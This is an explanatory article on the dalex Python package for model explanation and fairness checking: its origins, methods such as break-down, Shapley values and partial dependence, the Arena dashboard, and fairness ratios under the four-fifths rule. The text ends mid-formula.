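# dalex, the Python package by Przemysław Biecek's group for explaining machine learning models and checking their fairness

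## What dalex is, where it came from and how it wraps a model

dalex is an open-source Python package for examining predictive models, programs that learn from past cases to estimate an outcome from a table of variables: whether a borrower will repay, say, or what a flat will sell for. A user hands it a trained model and some data, and can then compute which variables moved a given prediction, how the model responds across the whole dataset, and whether its errors fall more heavily on one group of people than on another. Przemysław Biecek's research group at the Warsaw University of Technology released the package in April 2020. The same group had already written an older package, DALEX, for the statistical language R. Only the capitals tell the two names apart.

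The models that most need a tool like dalex are often called black boxes. In *DALEX*, the paper that introduced the R package, Biecek (2018) argues that neural networks and ensembles (which pool the outputs of many smaller models) have so many parameters that an ordinary person cannot follow how an input becomes a prediction. The methods in both the R and Python packages are model-agnostic, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs and so work whatever its internal structure.

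### Opaqueness debt and responsible machine learning

In *dalex*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2021) use the term "opaqueness debt" for the problems that build up when people run models nobody understands. They say these include a higher risk of discrimination, results that others cannot reproduce, and performance that declines because of data drift, the change over time in the data a model receives. The metaphor comes from software engineering, where a shortcut taken now creates extra work later. Biecek had used it in 2018, when he listed a smaller "hidden debt" among the benefits of interpretability.

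This diagnosis is fairly loose. The earlier version of the paper, *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020), offers opaqueness debt as motivation and does not measure how much of these harms comes from opacity rather than, for instance, bad data. A scoring formula that anyone can read may also discriminate or become outdated.

Baniecki and colleagues propose "responsible machine learning", the phrase in the package's subtitle, as the remedy. They use the term to mean combining explainability, fairness and interactivity in one tool, where interactivity means that a user can examine a model through a series of questions instead of reading one fixed chart. They acknowledge that other writers include more in the term, and they leave security, safety, accountability and privacy to future work. The remedy fits some parts of the debt better than others. The fairness functions apply directly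 to discrimination, but drift is harder to handle because the central object in dalex holds one fixed dataset. A user who suspects drift has to build a second object on newer data and compare the two.

Biecek has since taken a sharper position on what explanations are for. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide the field into a BLUE culture, which explains decisions to customers and patients so that they can trust or challenge them, and a RED culture, which helps developers and auditors find out what a model has learned and where it fails. They think RED has had too little attention, and they want explanations to be used to question models, whereas much of the field uses them to justify models' outputs. They name DALEX as a possible basis for RED tools, although their table lists its slogan, "responsible models", under BLUE.

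### From R to Python

DALEX reached CRAN, the public archive of R packages, on 28 February 2018, according to R Observatory's *DALEX* page. The design that Biecek described in a paper that year is still recognisable in both the R and Python packages. A function called `explain()` wraps a model together with its data, each technique then returns a table of numbers, and a general plotting function draws the table for one model or for several on the same chart. The paper uses "explainer" to mean a technique, whereas in the Python package an Explainer is the wrapper. Version 1.0 of the R package, released in February 2020, dropped eight function names and added nineteen, including `predict_parts` and `model_parts`. The Python package appeared seven weeks later with the same vocabulary.

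The group wanted a Python version because so many models were built in Python, typically with scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. It had already made two tools, DALEXtra and pyDALEX, that brought such models into R for plotting, but both needed working installations of R and Python, which were a burden to maintain side by side. So in *XAI in Python with dalex*, Biecek announced a package that Wojciech Kretowicz and Hubert Baniecki had rewritten from scratch, "with identical functionalities and underlying philosophy". CRAN's *Package {DALEXtra}* page still offers DALEXtra as a way to wrap scikit-learn and keras models from within R.

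Python already had several explanation tools at the time. LIME approximates a model around one prediction with a simpler model, SHAP divides a prediction among the variables using a rule from game theory, and InterpretML gathers several methods in one library. Biecek mentions all three, and the only reason he gives for adding another is that dalex rests on an "expandable grammar" of model analysis, by which he means a small set of consistently named operations that users can combine and developers can extend. He and Tomasz Burzykowski describe this grammar at length in their book *Explanatory Model Analysis*. Baniecki and colleagues later added that some existing packages covered explanation while others covered fairness or dashboards, and they saw room for one layer that connected the methods to each other and to the many modelling libraries.

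That is an argument for dalex's convenience and consistency, not for its explaining predictions more accurately than LIME or SHAP, and dalex can call both of those packages for part of its output. Someone who only wants SHAP values for one model probably loses little by using the shap package directly. The argument is stronger for someone who wants to run five kinds of analysis on four models from different libraries.

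Within months, *dalex* grew beyond the package it was modelled on. The changelog on its page on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, dates the first release to 10 April 2020. In May the page still had the title *DALEX in Python*. The developers added fairness functions in October and the back end for Arena, a browser dashboard, in November, and they released version 1.0.0 on 29 December. By then they had also written the paper that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2021, with "Responsible Machine Learning" in its title.

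### Building an Explainer

Every analysis in dalex starts from an Explainer. *Package dalex*, the documentation for version 1.4.0, lists what a user can pass in. The model is the only compulsory argument, though most methods need more:

- `data`, a table of the input variables, without the outcome column
- `y`, the true outcomes, one for each row of the table
- `predict_function`, which takes the model and a table and returns one number per row
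- optional extras, such as sampling weights, a label for the charts, and the type of task (regression or classification)

dalex then works through these in a fixed order. It checks the table, the outcomes and the weights. It reads the model's class and, if the user has given no label, takes the last part of the class name. Next it settles the prediction function and the type of task, looking for suitable defaults where the user has left them out, and runs the function on the whole table. From the outcomes and the predictions it computes residuals, which by default are the true outcome minus the prediction, and finally it notes which software library the model came from. Each step prints a line or two, unless the user turns the messages off.

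For example, University of Warsaw's *Materials towards Homework 6* (2022), a notebook from a master's course with Biecek and Baniecki's names at the top, trains a model to predict which people aboard the *Titanic* survived. The model is an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 50 trees that are each at most two splits deep. The notebook holds out a third of the data for testing (729 rows with 7 input columns) and builds the Explainer on those rows.

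It also supplies its own prediction function, a few lines long. The function first converts any text columns to the categorical type of pandas, Python's usual library for tables. The model learned from categorical columns, so any table that dalex constructs during an analysis must reach it in that form. The function then gets the model's predicted probabilities and returns the second column, because an XGBoost classifier gives each person both a probability of death and a probability of survival, and dalex needs only one number.

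The printed report confirms the 729 rows and 7 columns and shows that dalex has converted the outcomes from a pandas Series to a plain array. The label is XGBClassifier and the task is classification. The predictions range from 0.026 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.333. The residuals have a mean of about −0.008, so the model is nearly right on average, but they range from −0.987 to 0.936, so it is badly wrong about some individuals. The lowest residual belongs to a person who died despite a predicted 98.7 per cent chance of survival. The report also includes a warning that the prediction function accepts only pandas tables and has problems with bare numerical arrays.

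Calling `model_performance()` on this Explainer returns an accuracy of 0.794 and an AUC of 0.810. Accuracy is the share of people the model classifies correctly when any probability above 0.5 counts as survival. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen victim, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. The notebook also reports a recall of 0.582 and a precision of 0.730, and the counts can be worked out from these figures. Of the 729 people, 237 survived. The model predicted survival for 189 and was right about 138, so it missed 99 survivors. Predicting death for everybody would have given an accuracy of 0.675, about 12 percentage points below the model's.

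`model_performance()` returns an object with a `result`, which is a pandas table, and a `plot` method, which draws the table as an interactive chart. The other methods follow the same pattern. The `plot` method also accepts further explanation objects, so a user can compare two models by passing the second model's explanation to the first one's `plot`. To compare only the numbers, the University of Warsaw notebook stacks the result tables of several models. Methods whose names begin with `predict_` mostly explain a single prediction (a predict-level explanation), and those that begin with `model_` explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset (a model-level explanation).

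### What goes wrong when the inputs are wrong

dalex knows a model only through the prediction function, so a mistake there spreads to everything downstream. Since version 0.2.2, of September 2020, the Explainer has printed a warning when the function fails or returns something other than a one-dimensional array. This catches crude mistakes. It cannot catch a function that returns the wrong numbers in the right shape.

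If the *Titanic* function returned the first column of probabilities instead of the second, the array would still hold one number per person, but every explanation would present the chance of death as the chance of survival. Being a woman would appear to lower a passenger's chance of surviving. The printed mean prediction would be 0.667, although only a third of the people survived, and the AUC would be 0.19.

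A subtler mistake is to return the model's yes-or-no classes instead of probabilities. Accuracy would stay at 0.794, because dalex cuts the probabilities at one half anyway, but AUC would fall to about 0.74 and any chart of the model's response would change in jumps. In both cases, a user can spot the error from the printed range and mean, which is a good reason to leave the messages on.

Errors in the data can be harder to notice. When dalex converts the outcomes to a plain array, it discards their row labels and then matches outcomes to rows by position. If the user has sorted only one of them, the performance figures and variable importance will be meaningless. An attribution for a single prediction will still look sound, because `predict_parts` does not use the true outcomes. An Explainer built on the model's training data will also usually report better performance than the model would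 achieve on new cases.

Users can also easily leave the outcome column in the table by accident. *Package dalex* warns that some functions may then not work properly. The R package once checked for this automatically, but the developers have disabled the check, so R users, at least, now have to look for the mistake themselves. The disabled lines, which compared each column with the outcomes, are still in *R/explain.R*, the source code of the `explain()` function, along with a pointer to a bug report.

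### How far the two packages match in 2026

The current versions are 1.8.0 for Python, from January 2026, and 2.5.4 for R, from July 2026. Both have `predict_parts`, `predict_profile`, `model_parts`, `model_profile`, `model_performance` and `model_diagnostics`, so someone who knows one package can read code written for the other. The settings of these functions have diverged, as a comparison with the R manual shows (Biecek, 2026, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation*). The Python defaults below come from the 1.4.0 documentation, and the changelog up to 1.8.0 lists no change to them.

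| | Python dalex | R DALEX |
|---|---|---|
| Default method of `predict_parts` | break-down with interactions | plain break-down |
| Rows sampled by `model_parts` | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rows sampled by `model_profile` | 300 | 100 |
| Predictions per row | one | one, or one for each class |
| LIME | built in, using the lime package | separate package, DALEXtra |
| Kernel SHAP | through the shap package | built in since July 2025 |
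| Residuals of similar cases (`predict_diagnostics`) | absent | built in |
| Fairness checks | built in | separate package, fairmodels |
| Arena dashboard | built in | separate package, arenar |

The difference in the first row matters most in practice. The same call on the same model can produce a different chart in each language, because Python's default may attribute an effect to a pair of variables jointly, while R's attributes effects to each variable alone. In August 2020 the Python developers set the sample size for `model_profile` to 300 rows "to comply with the R version", but the R manual now gives 100.

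The R and Python packages differ more deeply in how they handle models that choose among three or more classes. The R package accepts the probabilities for all classes at once and calculates the residual as one minus the probability of the true class. A Python user has to write a prediction function that picks out one class, then repeat the analysis for each of the others. Python users can run Kernel SHAP, which estimates a prediction's SHAP values from the model's outputs on many altered inputs, by having dalex call the shap package, so the two packages differ less on this method than it may appear from the table.

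The Python package has clearly gone beyond DALEX, the R package it grew out of, by including fairness checks and a dashboard. Neither is in the DALEX function list on ModelOriented, the group's software collection. R users can still do this work, but they have to find and install the companion packages first.

Biecek's 2020 phrase "identical functionalities" does not describe the packages today, and it was not quite accurate at the time. The first Python release had six methods, while version 1.0 of DALEX, released seven weeks earlier, already included `model_diagnostics` and `predict_diagnostics`. The Python package gained `model_diagnostics` in August 2020, and its PyPI changelog never mentions `predict_diagnostics`. The phrase is reasonably accurate for the common core of attributions, profiles, importance and performance. Even there, anyone who moves an analysis from one language to the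 other should set the method and the number of sampled rows explicitly.

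## How dalex explains predictions and compares models interactively

Baniecki and colleagues give each kind of explanation its own method on the Explainer.

| What the user wants to know | dalex method | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved this prediction? | `predict_parts` | break-down, Shapley values |
| What if one input were different? | `predict_profile` | ceteris paribus profile |
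| What simple rule fits the model near this case? | `predict_surrogate` | LIME, through the lime package |
| Which inputs does the model's accuracy depend on? | `model_parts` | permutation importance |
| How does the average prediction vary with an input? | `model_profile` | partial dependence, accumulated local effects |
| Where are the errors? | `model_diagnostics` | residuals |
| What simple model imitates this one overall? | `model_surrogate` | small decision tree |

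dalex does most of these calculations itself. Besides calling lime, it can call the shap package from `predict_parts`, for a single prediction, and from `model_parts`, where the importance of a variable is the average size of its SHAP values over many rows.

### Break-down

Break-down starts from the model's mean prediction over the Explainer's data. dalex takes the case in question, copies its value for one variable into every row, runs the model again and records how far the mean has moved. It then does the same with a second variable, keeping the first in place, and carries on until every row is a copy of the case. The contribution of the variable in position j is

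v(j) = mean prediction with variables 1 to j fixed − mean prediction with variables 1 to j−1 fixed

so the starting mean and the contributions always add up to the prediction.

Suppose a model computes f = x₁·x₂, where each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean prediction is 0.25. For the case (1, 1), the model predicts 1, which leaves a difference of 0.75 to explain. Fixing x₁ at 1 raises the mean prediction to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. Then fixing x₂ at 1 raises it to 1, a contribution of 0.5. Reversing the order swaps the two contributions, so the input fixed second gets twice as much credit even though both play the same role in the formula.

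The same thing can happen with real data. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a draft chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's *Explanatory Model Analysis*, gives an example using males aboard the *Titanic*. Of all the males, 20.5 per cent survived, but 11 of the 12 boys in second class did. The survival rate for all second-class males was only 13.5 per cent, so if class comes first, it contributes −7.0 percentage points and being a boy contributes +78.2. The rate for all boys was 40.7 per cent, so if age comes first, it contributes +20.2 points and second class contributes +51.0 instead of −7.0.

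The default in Python dalex, break-down with interactions, tries to catch such cases. It measures how far each variable moves the mean on its own, then how far each pair moves it, and takes the difference:

interaction(i, j) = effect of the pair − effect of i alone − effect of j alone

For the multiplication model, the interaction is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. dalex ranks the single effects and the interactions by size, and a pair that ranks high enough gets a joint bar in the chart.

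The draft chapter applies this to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and to an eight-year-old first-class passenger called Johnny D. His predicted chance of survival is 0.422, compared with a mean of 0.235. Travelling first class alone would raise the mean by 0.185 and his fare of 72 alone would raise it by 0.143, but together they raise it by only 0.098. A fare of 72 was high for the ship but below the median for first class, so the combination indicates a cheap first-class ticket. The chart therefore shows fare and class as a single bar, which adds 0.039 after age has added 0.269.

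Searching for pairs takes more computation as the number of variables grows, with 28 effects to calculate for seven variables and 5,050 for a hundred. The procedure also has no significance test, so it may pick out a pair by chance in a small dataset.

### Shapley values

Shapley values remove the dependence on order by averaging over it. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a coalition among its players; here the variables are the players and the prediction is the gain. For p variables, the value of variable j is

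φ(j) = (1/p!) × the sum, over all p! orderings, of the contribution of j in that ordering

The multiplication example has two orderings, so each input gets (0.25 + 0.50)/2 = 0.375. The seven *Titanic* variables have 5,040 orderings, so software usually samples them. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, gives 25 random orderings as the default in the R package. In Python, the option `shap` runs dalex's own sampling, and `shap_wrapper` calls the shap package, which has a much faster algorithm for tree-based models.

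For Johnny D, the chapter reports contributions of +0.253 for age, −0.094 for being male, +0.025 for class and +0.014 for fare, with the other three variables near zero. The seven contributions add up to the gap between 0.235 and 0.422. But the small figures for class and fare are averages of contributions that change sign from one ordering to the next, and the chapter advises caution in reading them. For Henry, a 47-year-old passenger, the contribution of fare averages 0.002 but ranges from −0.032 to 0.070. A user who sees only the average will probably conclude that his fare did not matter.

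Averaging also hides what kind of model produced the numbers. A second model, f = 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.5, on the same two inputs, also has a mean of 0.25, a prediction of 1 for (1, 1) and Shapley values of 0.375 each, so the two charts are identical. Yet if x₂ falls to 0, the multiplication model predicts 0 and the additive one predicts 0.25. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), by Alicja Gosiewska and Biecek, targets this family of methods, noting that SHAP, LIME and break-down were widely used but little work had examined the quality of their results.

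### Ceteris paribus profiles and local surrogates

A ceteris paribus profile ("other things being equal") can tell those two models apart. dalex holds the case fixed except for one variable, moves that variable through a range of values z, and plots the prediction:

g(z) = f(the case, with xⱼ set to z)

For the case (1, 1), the profile of x₁ runs from 0 to 1 in the multiplication model and from 0.25 to 1 in the additive model. The profile describes the model's response, which may differ from what would happen if somebody changed the variable in the real world. It also changes only one variable at a time, so a user who wants to know about a joint change has to run the model on the altered case.

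`predict_surrogate` runs LIME, which fits a simpler model to the original model's predictions for altered copies of the case. Gosiewska and Biecek point out that sparse explanations like these match the original model less closely the simpler they are.

### Methods for the whole model

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one column loses its meaning. dalex shuffles the column, which keeps its values but breaks their link to the outcome, and compares the loss before and after:

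importance(j) = loss with column j shuffled − loss on the intact data

dalex can measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values, without retraining the model. According to *Step 6. Variable-importance*, part of an online guide from Biecek's group, dalex by default measures loss with root mean square error for regression and 1 − AUC for classification. Because shuffling is random, a user should repeat it and look at how much the results vary.

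*Variable's Importance*, a draft chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, applies the method through the R package to three models of apartment prices. Subtracting the loss on the intact data from its figures gives:

| | Linear model | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on intact data | 282 | 803 | 985 |
| Rise from shuffling district | 737 | 50 | −34 |
| Surface area | 333 | 78 | 112 |
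| Floor | 204 | 71 | 88 |
| Construction year | 0 | 49 | 57 |
| Number of rooms | 12 | 32 | −5 |

District is by far the most important variable in the linear model, ranks third in the forest, and has a negative score in the support vector machine, meaning that model's predictions got slightly better when the districts were randomized. These scores show how much each model relies on a variable, which may differ from how much the variable affects apartment prices. The forest and the support vector machine make little use of district, and their errors are about three times as large as the linear model's, so their rankings are poor evidence of what drives prices.

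Partial dependence, the default in `model_profile`, is the average of the ceteris paribus profiles of all n rows:

PD(z) = (1/n) × the sum, over rows i, of f(row i, with xⱼ set to z)

In the multiplication model, the partial dependence of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, but no individual row follows that curve. The profile rises to 1 for rows where x₂ is 1 and stays flat for rows where x₂ is 0. dalex can draw the individual profiles alongside the average, which makes such splits visible.

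To compute accumulated local effects, dalex divides the variable's range into narrow bins. For each bin, it takes only the rows that fall inside it, computes each row's prediction with the variable set to the bin's upper edge minus its prediction at the lower edge, and averages the differences. The curve's height at z is the running total of those averages up to z, plus a constant that centres the curve.

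The last two methods are simpler. `model_diagnostics` returns the residuals, which a user can plot against the predictions or any input to find regions where the model tends to predict too high or too low. `model_surrogate` fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions, which a person can read in place of the model. The tree is useful only to the extent that its predictions match the model's, so the user has to check that first.

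### When inputs move together

Most of these methods replace a value in a row with one from elsewhere. If the inputs are strongly correlated, this may produce an impossible row, such as a third-class passenger with a first-class fare, and the model has to extrapolate.

Suppose that in the multiplication example x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The mean prediction is now 0.5. When break-down fixes x₁ at 1, the mean stays at 0.5, so x₁ gets a contribution of zero and x₂ gets the whole 0.5. But fixing x₁ at 1 turns half of the rows into (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. Shapley values split the credit evenly, at 0.25 each, but they also rely on combinations that never occur.

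Individual permutation importance scores can also understate the value of correlated columns, because when one is shuffled, the others still supply much of the same information. For example, if a model averages two identical 0/1 columns and predicts the outcome perfectly, shuffling one column raises the root mean square error from 0 to 0.35, while shuffling both together raises it to 0.71. With ten copies instead of two, each would appear almost worthless.

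Accumulated local effects handle correlation better than partial dependence because they change each row's value only within its own bin. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the partial dependence of x₁ in the multiplication model is the straight line x₁/2. The accumulated local effect is the curve x₁²/2, which steepens because rows with a high x₁ also have a high x₂. This curve describes how the model responds to x₁ among rows like those in the data.

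There is also some evidence against accumulated local effects. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of neural networks trained on six datasets, one layer after another. Accumulated local effects often changed much less than partial dependence did, which is a bad sign because an explanation should change when the model is badly damaged. However, they used a version of accumulated local effects specific to neural networks, so the result may not apply to the version in dalex.

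The aspect module, added to dalex in 2021, explains correlated variables as a group, called an aspect. The guide from Biecek's group presents it as the Python implementation of the triplot, a chart that *Triplot* (Pękala, Woźnica and Biecek, 2021) introduced with an R package of the same name. Its three panels show the importance of single variables, a tree that joins variables in order of their correlation, and the importance of each group the tree forms. Users can also define the groups by hand.

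For a whole model, the R package shuffles all the columns in a group together. For a single prediction it works in four steps:

1. It samples rows from the data.
2. In each row it picks one or two aspects at random and replaces their values with those of the case.
3. It records how much each prediction changes.
4. It fits a linear regression of those changes on which aspects it replaced, and the coefficients are the contributions.

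Pękala and colleagues tried this on a random forest that predicts footballers' market value. Ball control and dribbling, which have a correlation of 0.95, have a joint importance of 3.83. Six other correlated skills, including finishing, volleys and penalties, have a joint importance of only 3.2, so a larger group is not always more important. The most important single variable is a player's reactions.

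Grouping gives credit to a group as a whole without dividing it among the variables, which is reasonable when the data cannot separate their effects. It does not prevent impossible combinations of values across groups that are still somewhat correlated. Pękala and colleagues also warn that the single-prediction method is unstable when the sample of rows is small, and that opposite changes can cancel out and make a group look unimportant. Their automatic grouping works only for numerical variables.

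### How the data can distort a profile

A partial dependence plot depends on the data as well as on the model. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For a positive x₁, the partial dependence is the share of rows in which x₂ is positive, so the same model gives 0.5 on one dataset and 0.9 on another.

Three of dalex's authors, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, had shown in 2022 that somebody could exploit this dependence and alter the data so that the plot tells a misleading story about an unchanged model. The 2024 paper puts a limit on the damage:

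change in PD ≤ 2B × d

Here B is the largest absolute value the model can predict, and d is the total variation distance between the old and new data, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the model predicts probabilities and the distance is 0.1, the curve can move by at most 0.2. In tests on a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, deliberate changes to the data could drastically alter the explanation in most cases, but on a synthetic dataset the curves were often hard to move. An auditor who receives a finished plot from a company should therefore ask for the model and recompute the plot on data from a source the auditor trusts.

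### Arena and explanation as a sequence of questions

Arena puts these charts for several models in one browser window. The user creates an Arena object, adds Explainers and the cases of interest, and opens the dashboard. The dashboard can show any of the added models and cases side by side, with charts of attributions, profiles, importance, performance, fairness and the raw data.

*Step 10. Model Deployment*, from the same online guide, describes two modes. In live mode, a server calculates each chart when the user asks for it. In the other, dalex calculates the charts beforehand and the dashboard only displays them. The guide recommends live mode for many models or large datasets, because preparing every chart in advance would take too long. Live mode requires a server that keeps running with the models and data loaded. Precomputed results don't need this server, but they cover only the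 cases prepared in advance.

The guide's example compares four models of the risk of dying from Covid: a decision tree, a random forest, a tuned random forest and a function written by hand. According to *Step 0. Hello model!*, the function is a table of death rates by age from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the public data are artificial, made to resemble real Polish records. Because the function uses only age, its permutation importance is zero for every other variable. In the random forest, shuffling age lowers AUC by 0.158 and shuffling cardiovascular disease lowers it by 0.021. A dashboard makes such differences quick to find, but they mean little unless all the Explainers hold the same data.

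In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) argue for a dashboard over a single chart because every explanation covers one aspect of a model and prompts a further question. They set out rules, the "grammar" of the title, for which kinds of explanation can usefully follow which. Their example is a model that values the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros. SHAP values show that age is the only variable that lowers the figure. A ceteris paribus profile then shows his value differing more than threefold between the youngest and oldest ages. The next step, a histogram, is the most useful because it shows that most players in the data are younger than he is, so the model, and therefore the profile, may be unreliable at his age. Partial dependence confirms that predicted value falls with age for players in general, about fivefold when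 their skills are held fixed. Since younger players probably have lower skills, the last step is to look at age and value in the raw data.

The sequence can also start with the whole model. *Explanation is a process* (Biecek, 2023), a tutorial that uses dalex, teaches variable importance and partial dependence before explanations of single predictions.

### A user study of combined explanations

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek also tested whether several explanations help people more than one does. They analysed the answers of 30 people with some training in data science, over half of them third-year undergraduates. The participants checked a random forest that predicted acute kidney injury in patients hospitalised with Covid. They judged whether the model had classified each of 12 patients correctly. It had misclassified six. Participants answered three times per patient, first after seeing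 a break-down chart, then after seeing an added ceteris paribus profile of the most important variable, and finally after seeing Shapley values and a second profile.

| Average over 12 patients | First screen | Second screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| "Definitely" answers | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

The rise in correct answers from the first to the third screen is statistically significant (p = 0.002 in a t-test), and most of it came with the first ceteris paribus profile. Part of the rise came from participants being more willing to answer, because "I don't know" counted as incorrect and fell from 12.8 to 5.2 per cent. Outright wrong answers fell from 35 to 29 per cent. Participants were sometimes overconfident. For one patient, 43 per cent gave a "definitely" answer on the second screen, when only 7 per cent were right. Of the 21 people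 who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of reading so many charts.

The design favours the combined explanations in two ways. Everyone saw the screens in the same order and no group reconsidered the first chart alone, so some of the improvement may come from a second and third look. The researchers also had three experts judge 24 patients using the full set of explanations, then kept the 12 on which the experts most agreed.

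The researchers implemented their grammar in modelStudio, an R tool that turns an explainer into a web page of precomputed charts, but participants saw only fixed images in an online questionnaire. The study did not test dalex or Arena. The results support showing a ceteris paribus profile next to a break-down chart, which a dalex user can do with two method calls. They do not show whether people do better when they choose the next question themselves.

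## How dalex checks group fairness and tries to correct it

An explanation can show that a model relies on gender, but not whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men. dalex checks group fairness with a separate method, `model_fairness`, which measures whether chosen selection and error rates are equal between groups, within a tolerance. It is for models that give a yes-or-no answer, and it closely follows the R package that Wiśniewski and Biecek (2022) describe in *fairmodels*.

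### From group labels to a verdict

The user gives `model_fairness` a group label for each row and the name of the privileged group, to which dalex compares all the others. The labels record a protected attribute such as sex or age, or a combination such as "older male". They do not have to be a column in the model's data, so a user can check for a gender gap in a model trained without gender data.

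dalex turns each predicted probability into a yes or no, normally at 0.5. Within each group it then counts the true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN), and computes five rates. For a lending model where "yes" means a good risk, they are:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of good borrowers the model approves |
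| Accuracy (ACC) | (TP + TN) / everyone | Share of applicants it classifies correctly |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of approved applicants who are good borrowers |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of bad borrowers it approves |
| Positive prediction rate (STP) | (TP + FP) / everyone | Share of applicants it approves |

STP stands for statistical parity, the usual name for equality of the last rate. dalex divides each group's rates by those of the privileged group. A second method, `fairness_check`, then tests whether

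ε < group's rate / privileged group's rate < 1/ε

where epsilon (ε) is the lowest acceptable ratio. The default is 0.8, so a ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

The verdict depends on how many of the five metrics have at least one ratio outside those limits. If none do, dalex prints that the model is fair in terms of the metrics checked. If one does, it prints that the model "cannot be called fair" but is not necessarily unfair, and that the user cannot approve it automatically. If two or more do, it prints that the model is "not fair".

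In *How to easily check if your Machine Learning model is fair?*, Wiśniewski runs the check on a decision tree that rates applicants in the German Credit dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loan records. Older men are the privileged group.

| | TPR | ACC | PPV | FPR | STP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 1.007 | 1.028 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.928 |
| Younger women | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.860 |
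| Younger men | 1.030 | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.999 | 0.986 |

Two ratios are below 0.8, but both are false positive ratios, so dalex counts them as one metric and gives the middle verdict. Among applicants who were bad risks, women were about 23 per cent less likely than older men to be approved by mistake. Wiśniewski thinks the model is unfair. Lowering epsilon to 0.76 would change the verdict to "fair".

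This reading holds only if 1 stands for the favourable outcome. Models that predict default or reoffending usually code the bad outcome as 1, so the user should reverse the coding before running the check. Otherwise, the positive prediction rate will be the rate at which the model predicts the bad outcome.

### The four-fifths rule and its critics

The 0.8 default comes from US employment regulation. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. dalex also applies the 0.8 threshold to four other rates, and it compares each group with one the user chooses, which may not have the highest rate.

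Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to turning the rule into a fairness metric. Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine on practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. They argue that failing the four-fifths test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and must also decide which population is the right comparison and whether a business necessity justifies the practice. Watkins and colleagues say the rule's main users are regulators with limited resources, who apply it to employment outside court. According to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development, a 1989 Wisconsin ruling similarly held that a failed four-fifths test creates no presumption of discrimination and that more reliable statistical tests exist.

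*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after US agencies issued the rule, showed that it can lead to large errors in both directions. Suppose an employer selects people from two groups at the same underlying rate of 50 per cent. With 20 people in each group, the ratio of their selection rates will fall outside 0.8 to 1.25 about half the time by chance. If each group instead has 10,000 people and the true ratio is 0.85, the employer will almost always pass, although chance could hardly explain the gap. dalex's check has the same weakness because it uses only the ratio and doesn't account for group size.

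Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also depends on whether the user counts "yes" or "no" outcomes. If a company accepts 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which passes, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

Wiśniewski defends 0.8 by arguing that any boundary is somewhat arbitrary, that demanding a ratio of exactly 1 would be pointless, and that 0.8 is the only known value recognised as a threshold for acceptable discrimination. Wiśniewski and Biecek acknowledge caveats about sample size and the boundary itself, but they still call the rule "an excellent guideline" and tell users to consider whether their case needs a different limit. These are reasonable arguments for an adjustable default, but they do not explain why a number that regulators chose for hiring rates should suit false positive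 rates, which are often small and so easily produce extreme ratios.

The rule's legal standing may also be weakening. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines containing the rule, with final action projected for November. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines.

### The choice of reference group

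With two groups, the choice of privileged group doesn't affect the verdict, because swapping them turns each ratio r into 1/r and the upper and lower limits are reciprocals of each other. The choice can matter with three groups. Suppose a model approves 50 per cent of group A, 42.5 per cent of group B and 60 per cent of group C. If A is privileged, the ratios for B and C are 0.85 and 1.20, and both pass. If B is privileged, the ratio for A is 1.18, which passes, but the ratio for C is 1.41, which fails.

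The original rule would flag this case, because it compares every group with group C, and B's rate is only 71 per cent of C's. A dalex user can therefore reproduce the rule by naming the group with the highest selection rate as privileged and looking only at the STP column. A fuller check repeats the analysis with each group as the reference. Doing this doesn't change the German Credit verdict, since only the false positive rate fails whichever of the four groups is the reference.

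### Why a fair model can fail

Wiśniewski and Biecek trace the metrics back to three broader criteria:

- **Independence:** the model's score does not depend on a person's group. Equal positive prediction rates express this.
- **Separation:** among people with the same true outcome, the score does not depend on group. This requires equal true positive and false positive rates.
- **Sufficiency:** among people with the same score, the true outcome does not depend on group. Equal positive predictive values are a weaker version of it.

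Except in special cases, no two of these can hold together. The reason is arithmetical. If p is the share of a group with the favourable outcome (its base rate), then

STP = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)
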